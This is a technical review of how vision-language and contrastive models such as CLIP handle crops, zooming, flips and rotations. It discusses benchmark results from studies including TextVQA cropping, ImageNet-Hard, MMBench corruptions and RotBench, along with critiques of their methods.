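*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a method that needs no retraining. It runs a trained encoder several times with the patch grid in different positions, then aligns and averages the outputs so that the result doesn't depend on a single grid position. Each added position requires another full run of the encoder. The method applies to dense predictions, which can be aligned and averaged because they give a value for each part of the image. Written answers, such as "two butterflies" for one grid position and "three" for another, can't be sensibly averaged this way.

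## Larger crops, lost surroundings and changed scale

Trimming a few pixels from a photograph leaves the scene intact, but cropping away half of it removes surroundings that helped indicate the label, may remove parts of the object, and makes what remains larger in the model's input. Each of these changes can introduce a labeling error or correct one.

In a photograph of a child at a kitchen table pushing a toy car, the hand and the table show that the car is only ten centimetres long. Cropping to the car removes them, so a model may now treat it as a real car. But if a contrastive model had labelled the whole photograph "kitchen", the same crop may correct the label. A tighter crop might cut off the wheels and leave a smooth red shape that could be a stapler, but it may help if it cuts off a misleading "taxi" sticker. Enlarging the crop makes the number on the car's door easier to read,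 but it also makes the toy about as large in the frame as a real car usually is.

### How large an object is in the model's input

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure an object's size by the number of visual tokens it spans on each side:

S = m × s / t

Here m is the object's width in the original image, s is the factor by which the software resizes the image, and t is the width of one visual token in pixels. For LLaVA-1.5, which has a 336-pixel input, t is 14 pixels, the width of one patch.

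Suppose an object is 40 pixels wide in an image of 1,024 pixels a side. The software scales the image by 336/1,024, which makes the object about 13 pixels wide and gives an S of 0.94, less than one patch. If a user first crops the image to a 256-pixel square around the object, the scaling factor becomes 336/256, the object is about 52 pixels wide and S is 3.75. The object's area is then 16 times as large, covering about 14 patches instead of less than one.

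Cropping an image around an object helps in two ways. The crop keeps the original pixels, whereas shrinking the whole image reduces roughly nine of them to one and destroys fine detail. The object also becomes larger, so it gets several patches to itself. In the small version, it shares its patch or patches with the background, so the encoder has to represent both in the same embeddings. Because of this second effect, enlarging an image that has already lost its detail can still improve an answer.

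A model can detect an object narrower than a token, because the token carries information from the pixels it covers. On artificial test images, Shi and colleagues found that the size at which models located half the objects ranged from below 0.3 tokens to 1.28 tokens. Newer models can locate much smaller objects. To find 90 per cent of the objects, with 90 per cent of the reported positions correct, Gemini 3.8 needed a size of 0.76 tokens and Gemini 4 needed 0.29.

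Commercial services also shrink large images. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) give the example of a car that is 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels, but only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude. To measure this effect, they printed five-character codes on plain grey backgrounds and marked each with a red ring, so that the codes would be easy to find but hard to read. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half the codes when the capitals were 4.2 pixels tall on a background 1,024 pixels wide. On a background 8,000 pixels wide, the capitals had to be 12.0 pixels tall for it to read half.

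They also shrank the images further, to the limit that earlier Claude models used. On the largest background, this reduced each side by a factor of 1.74. If shrinking were the full explanation, the smallest readable text size should have grown by the same factor. It grew by a factor of 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet. On the next largest background, it grew by a factor of only about 1.55 for both models, so shrinking explains much of the increase but not all of it.

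A crop enlarges an object in the model's input only if the software would have shrunk the full image more than the crop. A model that accepts the 1,024-pixel image at full size receives the object at 40 pixels wide before and after the crop. Some software makes objects smaller when it splits an image, because it first resizes the image to a fixed scale. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, this reduced the symbols on a small architectural drawing from 2.86 tokens to 1.40, and the share that GPT-5.4 found fell from 100 to 75 per cent.

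### Cropping that improves answers

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested whether small size causes errors. They used TextVQA questions for which they could locate the answer text. They first asked each question with the whole image alone. Then they added a second image, the smallest square crop containing the answer, enlarged to the model's input size. The model still received the whole image, so it lost none of the surroundings.

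Text counted as small if its box covered less than 0.5 per cent of the image, and as large if its box covered at least 5 per cent. In a 336-pixel input, a square box around small text is less than 24 pixels wide. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent.

| Model | Small text, whole image | Small text, crop added | Large text, whole image | Large text, crop added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12 | 56 | 36 | 46 |
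| InstructBLIP | 22 | 70 | 45 | 53 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39 | 70 | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen-VL | 56 | 70 | 69 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 76 | 69 | 72 |

The gains for small text are large, but I don't think size accounts for all of them.

The researchers placed each crop around the correct answer, so the crop also indicates which of several signs to read. LLaVA-1.5 improved by 6 points on large text, where enlargement matters less, and by 31 points on small text. The size effect is therefore probably real and large, though small text may also have more competing text around it.

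Zhang and colleagues argue that the models already attended to the right part of the image. In the four open models, they measured how much attention each part of the image received when the model generated the first token of its answer. The region containing the answer received more than its share in most layers, whether or not the model answered correctly. This makes it less likely that the crops helped only by directing attention to the right region, but a model can give a region extra weight without singling out the right word in it. When the researchers chose crops using these attention weights, without knowing the answer, LLaVA-1.5's score still rose from 42 to 62 per cent on V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs. Scores improved less on questions about counting or relations between objects, since a single crop shows only one region.

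The effect persists in models from 2026. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs, first with the photograph alone and then with an overview plus four or nine overlapping tiles. The tiles raised accuracy from 72.4 to 83.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 68.1 to 80.5 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7 to 83.7 per cent, mainly because OpenAI's default setting had rejected 215 of the photographs as too large, and the researchers counted each rejection as a wrong answer.

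Undoing the shrinkage explains only part of the gain. On the 304 questions where Claude received the photograph at full size, tiles still raised Haiku's accuracy by 12.2 points and Sonnet's by 5.3. Where Claude had shrunk the photograph, the gains were 16.8 and 17.2 points. Vohra and Xu think tiles also help because the object fills more of each image. The model also sees every object twice, in the overview and in a tile, which may help by itself.

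Shi and colleagues tested the effect of extra content more directly. They asked GPT-5.6 to find every copy of a given symbol on architectural drawings, sending the tiles either separately or eight to a request at the same scale. Packing the tiles together reduced the share of symbols found from 77 to 47 per cent, although half of the packed requests contained no more than four symbols. The symbols were the same size in both cases, so the model must have missed more of them because it had more to search through.

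*What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) finds that a zoom can help by removing the background, spreading the same pixels over more tokens, or recovering detail lost in the first resizing, and that none of these alone explains every improved answer. Each time the shrinkage from that resizing doubled, the odds that a correct answer required the lost detail rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. For questions about objects, the object's size predicted whether spreading the same pixels over more tokens was enough.

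### The best of 324 framings

An earlier study, *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), tested CLIP on 324 versions of each image, made by taking nine crops at each of 36 scales. Some versions zoomed in, while others zoomed out and added a black border. The study counted an image as solvable if CLIP labelled at least one version correctly.

CLIP labelled 82.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly with the standard framing, scored against an answer key that accepts several names for some images. It reached 98.8 per cent when the best of the 324 framings was chosen for each image. For about one image in six, the standard framing gave a wrong label and at least one other framing gave a correct one.

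Nobody could achieve 98.8 per cent in practice, because choosing the best framing requires knowing the correct label. Trying more framings also produces more lucky guesses. The researchers estimate that 324 random guesses among 1,000 classes would succeed for 32.4 per cent of images. But CLIP reached 97.6 per cent with just 36 framings, for which the estimate is 3.6 per cent, so luck explains little of the improvement.

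Zooming in on the centre of every image raised the accuracy of the five classifiers trained on ImageNet, but not that of CLIP. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP needs some background and struggles with tightly cropped objects. This would fit its training on captioned images from the web, since people rarely post a photograph that shows only the middle of an object.

The researchers then collected 10,980 images that CLIP had mislabelled in all 324 framings and called the set ImageNet-Hard. CLIP scored 1.9 per cent on it, a low score because the images were chosen for its failures. Sixty-eight versions of OpenCLIP, which were not used to select the images, all scored below 16 per cent, and the best classifier reached 39.0 per cent. Better cropping alone would not fix these errors, and some of the dataset's own labels are also a problem. The researchers estimate that 14.7 per cent of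 them are wrong or doubtful.

### Changing the surroundings without cropping

A crop changes the surroundings and the scale together. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues varied them one at a time in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) by placing 3D models of objects on photographic backgrounds. They used 54 kinds of object and 25 backgrounds showing sky, water, cities, homes or grass. A simple classifier on top of CLIP's embeddings labelled 72.2 per cent of new objects correctly in the standard setting. Accuracy fell by 25.4 points when the background varied, 19.8 when the object's size varied and 5.7 when its position varied. Retraining the whole encoder reduced the losses from background and size to about 17 points each.

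A new background can change the label while every pixel of the object stays the same. This doesn't prove that CLIP had been using the standard background as a clue. That background was not specific to one kind of object, so it gave little help in telling objects apart, and the new backgrounds may have interfered. An object pasted onto an unrelated scene is also more unusual than anything a crop produces.

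Image classifiers older than CLIP provide better evidence that a label can come from an object's surroundings. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix note in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that such networks can correctly classify regions that contain only background. If a network recognises a boat partly by the water, a crop that keeps the whole boat but removes the water can change the label.

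When a crop removes part of an object, the label can shift towards the part that remains. In an example from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), CLIP scored a full picture of a stingray as equally similar (0.312) to "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes". For a crop, the scores were 0.261 and 0.290, so the second description ranked higher. That description fits the crop, but it would be marked wrong if "stingray" were the only accepted answer. Automatic tiling can also cut up objects. A two-by-two split without overlap would have cut through 9 to 19 per cent of the objects in Shi and colleagues' data.

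### Minimal recognisable images

People also abruptly stop recognising objects when a crop gets slightly smaller. In *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues started with ten greyscale pictures and made each one progressively smaller or less sharp. If at least half the viewers recognised a patch, the researchers showed five slightly reduced versions of it to other people. They stopped when none of the five met that threshold. About 14,000 people took part, and each saw only one patch from any picture, so nobody could rely on having seen a larger version.

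The last recognisable patch is called a minimal recognisable configuration. The most damaging small reduction to such a patch lowered the share of people who recognised the object by an average of 57 percentage points. Losing the same detail would hardly matter in a full picture, where other parts also identify the object, but a minimal patch has nothing left to replace it.

Computer models showed a much smaller drop on these patches. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), which reviews the comparison, reports a drop of 0.14 for the models and 0.71 for people. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use visual features that the models lacked. But the researchers had chosen the patches at the point where people begin to fail, and models may begin to fail at a different point.

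Srivastava and colleagues therefore looked for crops where a small change altered the networks' own results. They tested every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs, and checked whether moving the region by one pixel or shrinking it by two changed the result from correct to incorrect or the reverse. A result counted as correct if the right label was among the network's top five. For ResNet, one of three networks tested, at least one two-pixel reduction changed the result for almost 8 per cent of regions with sides a fifth as long as the image's shorter side. The figure was almost 2 per cent for regions with sides four fifths as long as the image's shorter side.

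They showed 40 of these pairs to people, with separate groups seeing the two versions. Human accuracy differed by 14.5 percentage points on average, while the networks' confidence in the right label differed by 56. Accuracy and confidence are different measures, and this time the selection of pairs favoured people. Together, the two studies show that both people and networks have sharp breaking points, but in different places. The networks' fragile regions were often mostly background, while people's centred on meaningful parts such as an eagle's head.

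Another of their experiments separates the effect of losing content from the effect of moving the object. They gave a small network a step that keeps the strongest response wherever it occurs in the image. With this step, moving a tiny picture by one pixel on a black background changed the label in 10 per cent of cases, down from 75. But when they moved a crop window of the same size across a photograph, about 65 per cent of regions remained fragile, because handling movement well doesn't protect a network from what enters or leaves at the border.

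These experiments predate today's generative models, so their rates don't apply to those models. Anyone repeating the experiments would need to find each model's own minimal crops, because patches chosen for people or for ResNet would misidentify the point at which the model's recognition fails.

### Error or justified uncertainty

A wrong answer is an error if the crop still contains what a careful person needs to answer the question. When the crop has removed that evidence, the best answer is that the picture doesn't show it. A tester can check whether the evidence remains by marking the part of the image that contains the answer, as in TextVQA, or by showing the crop to people who haven't seen the original. Human viewers are an imperfect standard, because a network can sometimes use information that they miss. In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020), people usually couldn't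 recognise the smallest patches that a network could classify.

A confident answer without evidence is a fault even when it happens to be right. If a crop has cut off a car's number plate, a model that supplies a number is guessing. But a tentative answer based on the surroundings can be reasonable, such as saying that a blurred white bird on a beach is probably a gull.

Shrinking complicates this, because it can remove evidence from the model's input that is still in the user's file. A user who can read a sign on their own screen will consider "I can't tell" a failure, although it may be the right response to the image the model received. Vohra and Xu included the option "The image does not show enough detail to tell" in every question and scored it as wrong. They looked separately at the questions that a model got right with tiles and wrong with the whole photograph, where shrinking had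 probably hidden the detail.

In these cases Claude and Gemini both chose that option about half the time. But Gemini gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in 43 to 48 per cent of the cases, compared with only 5 to 9 per cent for Claude. The models ran at a low reasoning level and answered each question once, so some of the cases reflect chance.

Gemini was much more cautious with printed codes too small to read. It reported reading them or gave high confidence at most 14 per cent of the time. Vohra and Xu think the question format explains much of the difference, since multiple-choice questions always offer a plausible guess, while a code has to be exactly right. A contrastive model can decline to answer only if the user includes a candidate label for declining.

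## Mirrored and upside-down images

Flipping an image keeps every pixel and leaves each object's size and surroundings unchanged. Missing evidence, which explains many of the mistakes on cropped images, therefore can't explain mistakes on flipped ones.

A flip is also gentler on the patch grid than a small shift. Take an input of 224 pixels a side, cut into 14 columns of patches numbered 0 to 13. A horizontal flip moves the patch in column w to column 13 − w and reverses the 16 columns of pixels inside it. No pixel crosses into a neighbouring patch. The patch's embedding, which used to start out as Wx + b + p, now starts out as

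e′ = W(Rx) + b + p′

where Rx is the same list of colour values with the pixel columns reversed, and p′ is the code for the mirrored position. For a patch of plain wall, only the position changes, but a letter comes out backwards as well. A vertical flip does the same to the rows, so the two flips disturb the encoder's input to about the same degree. They don't do the same amount of damage.

### How far accuracy falls

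The most complete measurements come from Saxena and colleagues. They tested nine open generative models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3). The models answered 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, and had to reply with only the letter of an option. MMMU-Pro is much harder, with professional-level questions on subjects from music to pharmacy and ten options for each. On unaltered images, accuracy was 85 to 91 per cent on MMBench and 31 to 42 per cent on MMMU-Pro.

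The 133 altered settings consist of 42 kinds of corruption at three strengths each, plus seven changes that are either on or off. The following table shows averages over the nine models for five of these seven changes. Drops are in percentage points, and the other columns are percentages of all questions.

| Alteration | MMBench: accuracy drop | MMBench: right to wrong | MMBench: wrong to right | MMMU-Pro: accuracy drop | MMMU-Pro: right to wrong | MMMU-Pro: wrong to right |
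|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 12.4 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 12.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Colour channels swapped | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

(Another table in the paper gives a right-to-wrong rate of 12.3 per cent on MMBench for all seven on/off changes together. Their individual rates average only 6.8 per cent, which fits the accuracy drops much better, so the higher figure is probably a mistake.)

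On MMBench, a vertical flip lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest strength. The three exceptions were extreme enlargement, a rubber-sheet distortion and a blur that imitates a zooming camera. JPEG compression strong enough to leave visible blocks lowered the scores of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point.

Models still do much better with an upside-down image than with none. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images altogether, MMBench accuracy fell by 46.7 points on average, so the vertical flip eliminated about 22 per cent of the images' contribution. On MMMU-Pro the images contributed only 11.9 points, and a loss of 4.2 is about 35 per cent of that. Saxena and colleagues conclude that spatial changes harm perception far more than reasoning, which is true in raw points, but the models may have had less to lose on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro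 sample is also too small to rank the two flips, because the 0.6-point difference between them amounts to about three questions per model.

On MMBench, the vertical flip made six right answers wrong for every wrong answer it corrected, whereas gains and losses nearly cancelled out when Wani and colleagues shifted images. The six-to-one ratio largely reflects the nine models' high starting accuracy. They answered about 88 per cent of questions correctly before the flip, so there were few wrong answers to correct. The flip changed roughly 14 per cent of the right answers to wrong ones and 17 per cent of the wrong answers to right ones.

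The largest drops in the study, 26 to 34 points on MMBench, came from enlarging the image by a factor of six. Saxena and colleagues attribute them to artefacts from interpolation, the calculation of new pixels from their neighbours. This is hard to believe, because shrinking an image to 15 per cent of its size, which destroys detail, lowered scores by only 5 to 10 points. They report the enlargement factors (1.5, 3 and 6) but not whether the picture kept its new size. If the software cropped it to the original dimensions, only 44, 11 and 3 per cent of the picture would remain. The drops for the Qwen models, of 2, 13 and 29 points, look more like the effect of such a crop than of interpolation. Cropping is a guess, but until someone rules it out, the result is weak evidence about resampling.

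For each of the three InternVL models, between 8 and 10 per cent of the 133 settings removed more than a tenth of the model's MMBench accuracy, compared with between 4 and 5 per cent for the three Qwen models. Neither family improved steadily with size. Saxena and colleagues single out InternVL3.5 as sensitive to flips. Its 4-billion-parameter version went from right to wrong on 15.7 per cent of the MMBench questions under a vertical flip. A horizontal flip had almost no net effect on Molmo2-8B's MMMU-Pro score, but that score was only 31 per cent before the flip. Because the families use different encoders and training data, comparing them can't isolate what makes one more robust than another.

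### How much of the drop is error

Some of these marks may have been lost for correct descriptions of mirrored pictures, but Saxena and colleagues' appendix doesn't separate questions about left and right, position or text from the rest. The five MMBench categories it lists as having the largest average drops include picture style and attribute comparison, and none is about position. But those averages pool all 133 settings, only two of which are flips.

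The sizes of the drops give indirect evidence of how much of the loss comes from changed answers. Swapping the colour channels turns red things blue, which changes the right answer to many questions about colour, yet it lowered scores by only 3.2 points. Questions about colour therefore probably don't account for most of the 10.1 points lost under colour inversion. Both flips mirror any text, but a horizontal flip changes the answers to questions about left and right, while a vertical flip changes those about above and below. Unless MMBench asks far more about above and below, changed answers can't explain why the vertical flip lowered scores one and a half times as much as the horizontal flip.

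Rosenfeld and colleagues, who found that rotating images changed answers even to questions that don't depend on orientation, also tilted each picture 30 degrees left and right in their main experiment. This tilt leaves most things on the same side of the frame. Even so, Phi-3.5-Vision changed its answer on 16 per cent of the tilted NaturalBench images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 14 per cent and InternVL on 12 per cent. For Phi and InternVL, this was two to three times the rate under small shifts. The other four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, changed 7 or 8 per cent of their answers, not much more than under shifts.

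Text seems to be one weak point. Tilting the image changed 13 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about documents, but only 7 per cent of its answers on SEEDBench. Within SEEDBench, at least one of the two tilts changed the answer for 19 per cent of the images with questions about text or counting, compared with 9 per cent of those with questions about the whole scene.

However, tilting an image also requires the software to recompute every pixel, and the researchers enlarged the canvas to avoid cutting off the corners. A square picture tilted by 30 degrees needs a canvas 1.37 times as wide, so a model with a fixed input size receives the picture at 73 per cent of its original scale. Flips and quarter turns of a square picture avoid both complications.

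### Relations between objects under quarter turns

In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked eight models how the things in a picture relate to each other, such as who is doing what to whom, before and after turning the picture 90 degrees. The three commercial models had the following accuracy, in per cent, before and after a clockwise turn.

| Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
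|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5 → 82.6 | 86.1 → 80.9 | 80.1 → 73.3 |
| Reefknot, yes or no | 76.6 → 73.0 | 75.4 → 71.7 | 72.3 → 65.2 |
| R-Bench, yes or no | 80.2 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 48.9 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| MMRel, yes or no | 89.8 → 58.8 | 90.9 → 53.3 | 64.0 → 30.5 |

The five open models, which answered only the R-Bench questions, mostly lost between 1 and 6 points, and the direction of the turn made little difference. DeepSeek-Janus scored 64.66 per cent in all three orientations, but this is probably not evidence of robustness, because a model that gave every question the same answer would produce the same result.

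The scoring makes the collapse on MMRel hard to interpret. Shin and colleagues compared each answer with the one for the unturned picture, arguing that people mentally turn a picture upright and still see the same relations. This is surely right for "Is the man riding the horse?" But if a cup stands to the left of a plate, a clockwise quarter turn puts it above the plate, and "no" becomes a fair answer to "Is the cup to the left of the plate?" Claude scored 30.5 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected of a model that could no longer make sense of the pictures and guessed at random. It could have scored this low by correctly describing the turned pictures, or by leaning strongly towards "no".

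Reefknot gives better evidence of real errors. The researchers told GPT-5.1 how the picture had been turned, and its accuracy hardly improved. If it had been describing the turned pictures correctly, this information should have let it work out the answers for the upright ones. When a small separate program detected the orientation and turned the pictures back, GPT-5.1 came within half a percentage point of its original accuracy on both formats, for questions about perception and about actions. Shin and colleagues conclude that their remedies help only partly, which fits their attempts to clean up noisy images, but their figures for turned pictures show almost complete recovery.

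They left out half turns, so their results don't extend to upside-down pictures. They did this partly because half turns "largely preserve global object configurations", which is an odd reason, since a half turn swaps left with right and above with below for every pair of objects.

### CLIP and turned objects

Contrastive models offer a cleaner test because a flip or a quarter turn almost never changes the correct label for an ordinary object. In *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks*, Baltaji, Basu and Varshney (2023) gave CLIP randomly flipped and quarter-turned images from ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR100, two standard object-classification datasets, to test a repair that averages over the altered copies. CLIP lost accuracy on these images with all four encoders they tried. Two of the four were convolutional networks, so patches can't be the whole explanation. Because the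 test mixed flips with turns, it doesn't show how much mirroring alone would reduce accuracy, and the quarter turns may have caused most of the loss.

Turning the object instead of the picture also affects CLIP. Ibrahim and colleagues placed 3D models of objects on photographic backgrounds. Their main results used a trained classifier, but they also tested CLIP with text labels. In that test, its accuracy fell from 30.1 per cent to 16.0 when the object's pose varied, 18.4 when its size varied and 23.6 when the background varied. A version of CLIP trained on 2 billion images, five times as many, did no better, falling from 31.9 to 15.9 per cent as the pose varied. However, both versions had low accuracy to begin with, and the artificial scenes may have made the objects harder for both to recognise.

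*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, a 2025 paper, describes an experiment with real objects. The researchers photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus as they turned on a turntable, and compared each photograph with ten text descriptions. The toy's orientation had a statistically significant effect on all the similarity scores they measured, but this result doesn't show how often the label changed. Turning a real object also brings a different side into view. A toy elephant seen from behind has no visible trunk, so some of the change in the scores is reasonable.

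Ordinary image classifiers had this weakness before vision-language models did. In 2018, *Strike (with) a Pose* reported that they misidentified computer-generated versions of familiar objects in strange poses.

### Why orientation matters to the models

The most popular explanation is that nearly all training photographs are upright. People hold their cameras level and rotate sideways pictures before posting them. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this may explain the effect of tilting, and Saxena and colleagues take the damage from vertical flips as a sign of "strong orientation priors". Neither group tested the idea.

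The gap between the two flips is some evidence that models do better on the kinds of images they were trained on. A mirrored street looks like any other street apart from the lettering on its signs, but a street with the sky at the bottom hardly ever appears in a photo collection. Both flips change the encoder's input about equally, yet turning the image upside down does more harm. Azulay and Weiss found that their networks were stable under shifts mainly on pictures that resembled the training set. *RotBench* (2025) reports that models almost always recognise upright pictures as upright but do worse on turned ones.

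If models fail on rotated images because they were trained mostly on upright ones, training on rotated images should also help. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis on Google's Gemma-3, claims that further training on rotated images completely removed the model's rotation failures. This would show that the model can learn to cope with rotation, but it wouldn't prove that a shortage of rotated images caused the failures, because extra training can fix weaknesses that have other causes. Proof would require comparing two models that differ only in how many rotated images they were trained on.

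Position codes are the best-tested part of the explanation. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) left the pixels unchanged but gave each patch the horizontal position it would have in the mirror image. InternVL3's encoder adds a learned position code to each patch, so this edit replaces p with p′ in the formula above and keeps x the same. In Qwen2.5-VL, the exchange of information between two patches depends on the offset between them, and the edit reverses the direction of every horizontal offset.

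After the edit, the models often answered as if the picture were flipped. For the main model from each of three series (Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3), the answers to left–right questions matched those for a real flip in 84 to 93 per cent of cases. The language model also encodes positions, but mirroring its horizontal positions changed at most 2.8 per cent of the answers that the models had got right for both the original and the flipped picture. So the information about left and right comes mainly from the image encoder. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, most of the effect came from the last of the four encoder layers in which every patch can exchange information with every other.

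The questions had only two options, so any disturbance that changed an answer would count as a match. Cui and colleagues checked for this by scrambling the positions in other ways. Sliding them by half the width of the grid also reversed most answers. Random scrambles reversed more answers when they swapped the order of the two objects than when they preserved it, by 19 to 31 percentage points. The direction therefore matters, but part of the 84 to 93 per cent comes from disturbing the positions at all.

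More importantly, the answers to these questions should change when an image is mirrored. The experiment helps explain how a model can correctly recognize that a cup has moved to the other side of a plate. It does little to explain why a model would stop labeling a teapot as a teapot when the image is upside down. Position codes do rule out the easy remedy of making the encoder produce exactly the same output for a picture and its mirror image, because the rest of the model could then not tell left from right. To answer questions about both where objects are and what they are, a model has to keep information about orientation and learn when to ignore it.

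As another explanation, Saxena and colleagues hypothesise that certain alterations scramble the fine structure inside patches, producing embeddings unlike any the later layers have learned to use. This fits the results for "glass blur", which jumbles neighbouring pixels and lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.1 points at its mildest setting. But the Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the mildest setting and only 4.1 at the strongest, the opposite of what the hypothesis would suggest (perhaps the heavier blur smooths over the jumbled pixels). Flips fit the hypothesis even less well, because they reverse the structure inside each patch without scrambling it. CLIP's convolutional versions also have trouble with rotated images, even though they don't use patches.

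Training data may also matter, because developers have a reason not to train vision-language models on mirrored pictures. Flipping a photograph makes a caption like "a woman with a guitar in her left hand" false and a shop sign in the picture unreadable, whereas plain class labels such as "guitar" and "shop" stay correct. None of these experiments compares the same model trained with and without mirrored images, so it is unclear how much leaving them out hurts performance. Their absence could not explain the larger drop under vertical flips, because horizontally mirrored photographs would give a model no practice with upside-down ones.

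### How people compare

Orientation affects people too. Turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognise, more so than for most other objects. People recognise ordinary objects in unusual orientations very well if they have time. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports the percentage of correct answers people gave after seeing an object for different lengths of time.

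| Viewing time | Upright objects | Objects in unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| Unlimited | 98.0 | 98.9 |

When people saw an image for 40 milliseconds, an unusual pose lowered their accuracy by 20 points, about as much as some of the worst alterations lowered the models' accuracy. With unlimited time, the pose didn't lower their accuracy at all, and they took only about 2 seconds to decide. The brain evidently does some additional work on an oddly placed object, and a brief glimpse cuts that work short. The networks in the study also failed on unusual poses, as people did when hurried, but they didn't make all the same mistakes. The study used objects turned in space, so its percentages can't be compared directly with those for flipped photographs.

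Reasoning at length before answering did not consistently help the two versions of Qwen3-VL that Saxena and colleagues tested. Averaged over all 133 settings, the smaller one lost 1.8 points on MMBench, compared with about 1.9 for its counterpart that answers at once, and the larger one lost 3.0 points, compared with about 2.5. These models do their extra reasoning in words after the encoder has processed the picture, whereas a person puzzling over an upside-down object can keep looking at it. The averages include noise, blur and all the other changes, however, so longer reasoning may still help with flips in particular.

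## Whether models can tell that an image has been turned

A person who sees an upside-down photograph of a teapot recognises the teapot and notices that the photograph is upside down. The same person can work out that a 6 would look like a 9 if it were turned upside down. These three abilities usually go together in people, but a vision-language model can have one without the others, so each needs its own test.

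| Ability | What the model receives | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the label | An upside-down teapot | What is this? | A teapot |
| Recognising the turn | An upside-down teapot | Which way up is the picture? | Upside down |
| Predicting the result | An upright 6 | What would this look like upside down? | A 9 |

As with mirrored pictures, a model that kept its labels by ignoring orientation couldn't tell that a picture had been turned. Predicting how a picture would look after a turn is harder than recognising the turn, because the model isn't shown the turned picture and has to work it out.

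Shin and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.1 how they had turned a picture wasn't enough to ensure a correct answer.

### Four orientations of one photograph

*RotBench*, which appeared in August 2025 and was revised in January 2026, is the most direct test of whether models can recognise that an image has been turned. The researchers cropped photographs from an existing collection to squares, so that the outline would not reveal the rotation, and turned each one counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The model then chose one of the four angles for each version.

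Some photographs look much the same any way up, such as a plain table seen from directly above. One annotator discarded these and passed doubtful cases to three evaluators, who threw out any photograph that at least two of them got wrong. The benchmark has a set of 300 photographs and another of 50, but 25 photographs appear in both, so it has 325 different photographs rather than the stated 350. The small set consists entirely of doubtful cases, yet the evaluators scored 97 to 99 per cent on it in every orientation. The filtering raised this figure slightly, but it removed only two photographs.

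The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered for the large set, and the others for the small one.

| | Upright | 90° counter-clockwise | 180° | 270° counter-clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 69 | 93 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99 | 51 | 5 | 9 |
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
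| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96 | 38 | 48 | 30 |
| Molmo-7B-O | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scores for upright photographs are weak evidence on their own that a model can recognise orientation. Molmo-7B-O, a small open model, got 100 per cent by answering "upright" every time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also usually called upside-down photographs upright. GPT-4o's score of 93 per cent reflects real recognition, because it almost never called an upright photograph upside down. The small set has only 50 photographs, so a model's score for one orientation is uncertain by up to 14 points either way, and the ranking of GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is not very reliable.

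None of the models reliably distinguished a clockwise quarter turn from a counterclockwise one. A model that always noticed when a photograph was on its side, and then guessed the direction, would average 50 per cent across the two columns for sideways images. GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged between 44 and 50 per cent.

GPT-4o seems to guess the direction. When the researchers gave it only sideways photographs and asked whether each had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, it answered "counter-clockwise" about 85 per cent of the time and got 289 of 600 right. GPT-5 got 78 of 100 right on the small set. This suggests that GPT-5 can often work out the direction when the question indicates that the photograph is sideways, so some of its errors in the main test must come from labelling sideways photographs as upright or upside down.

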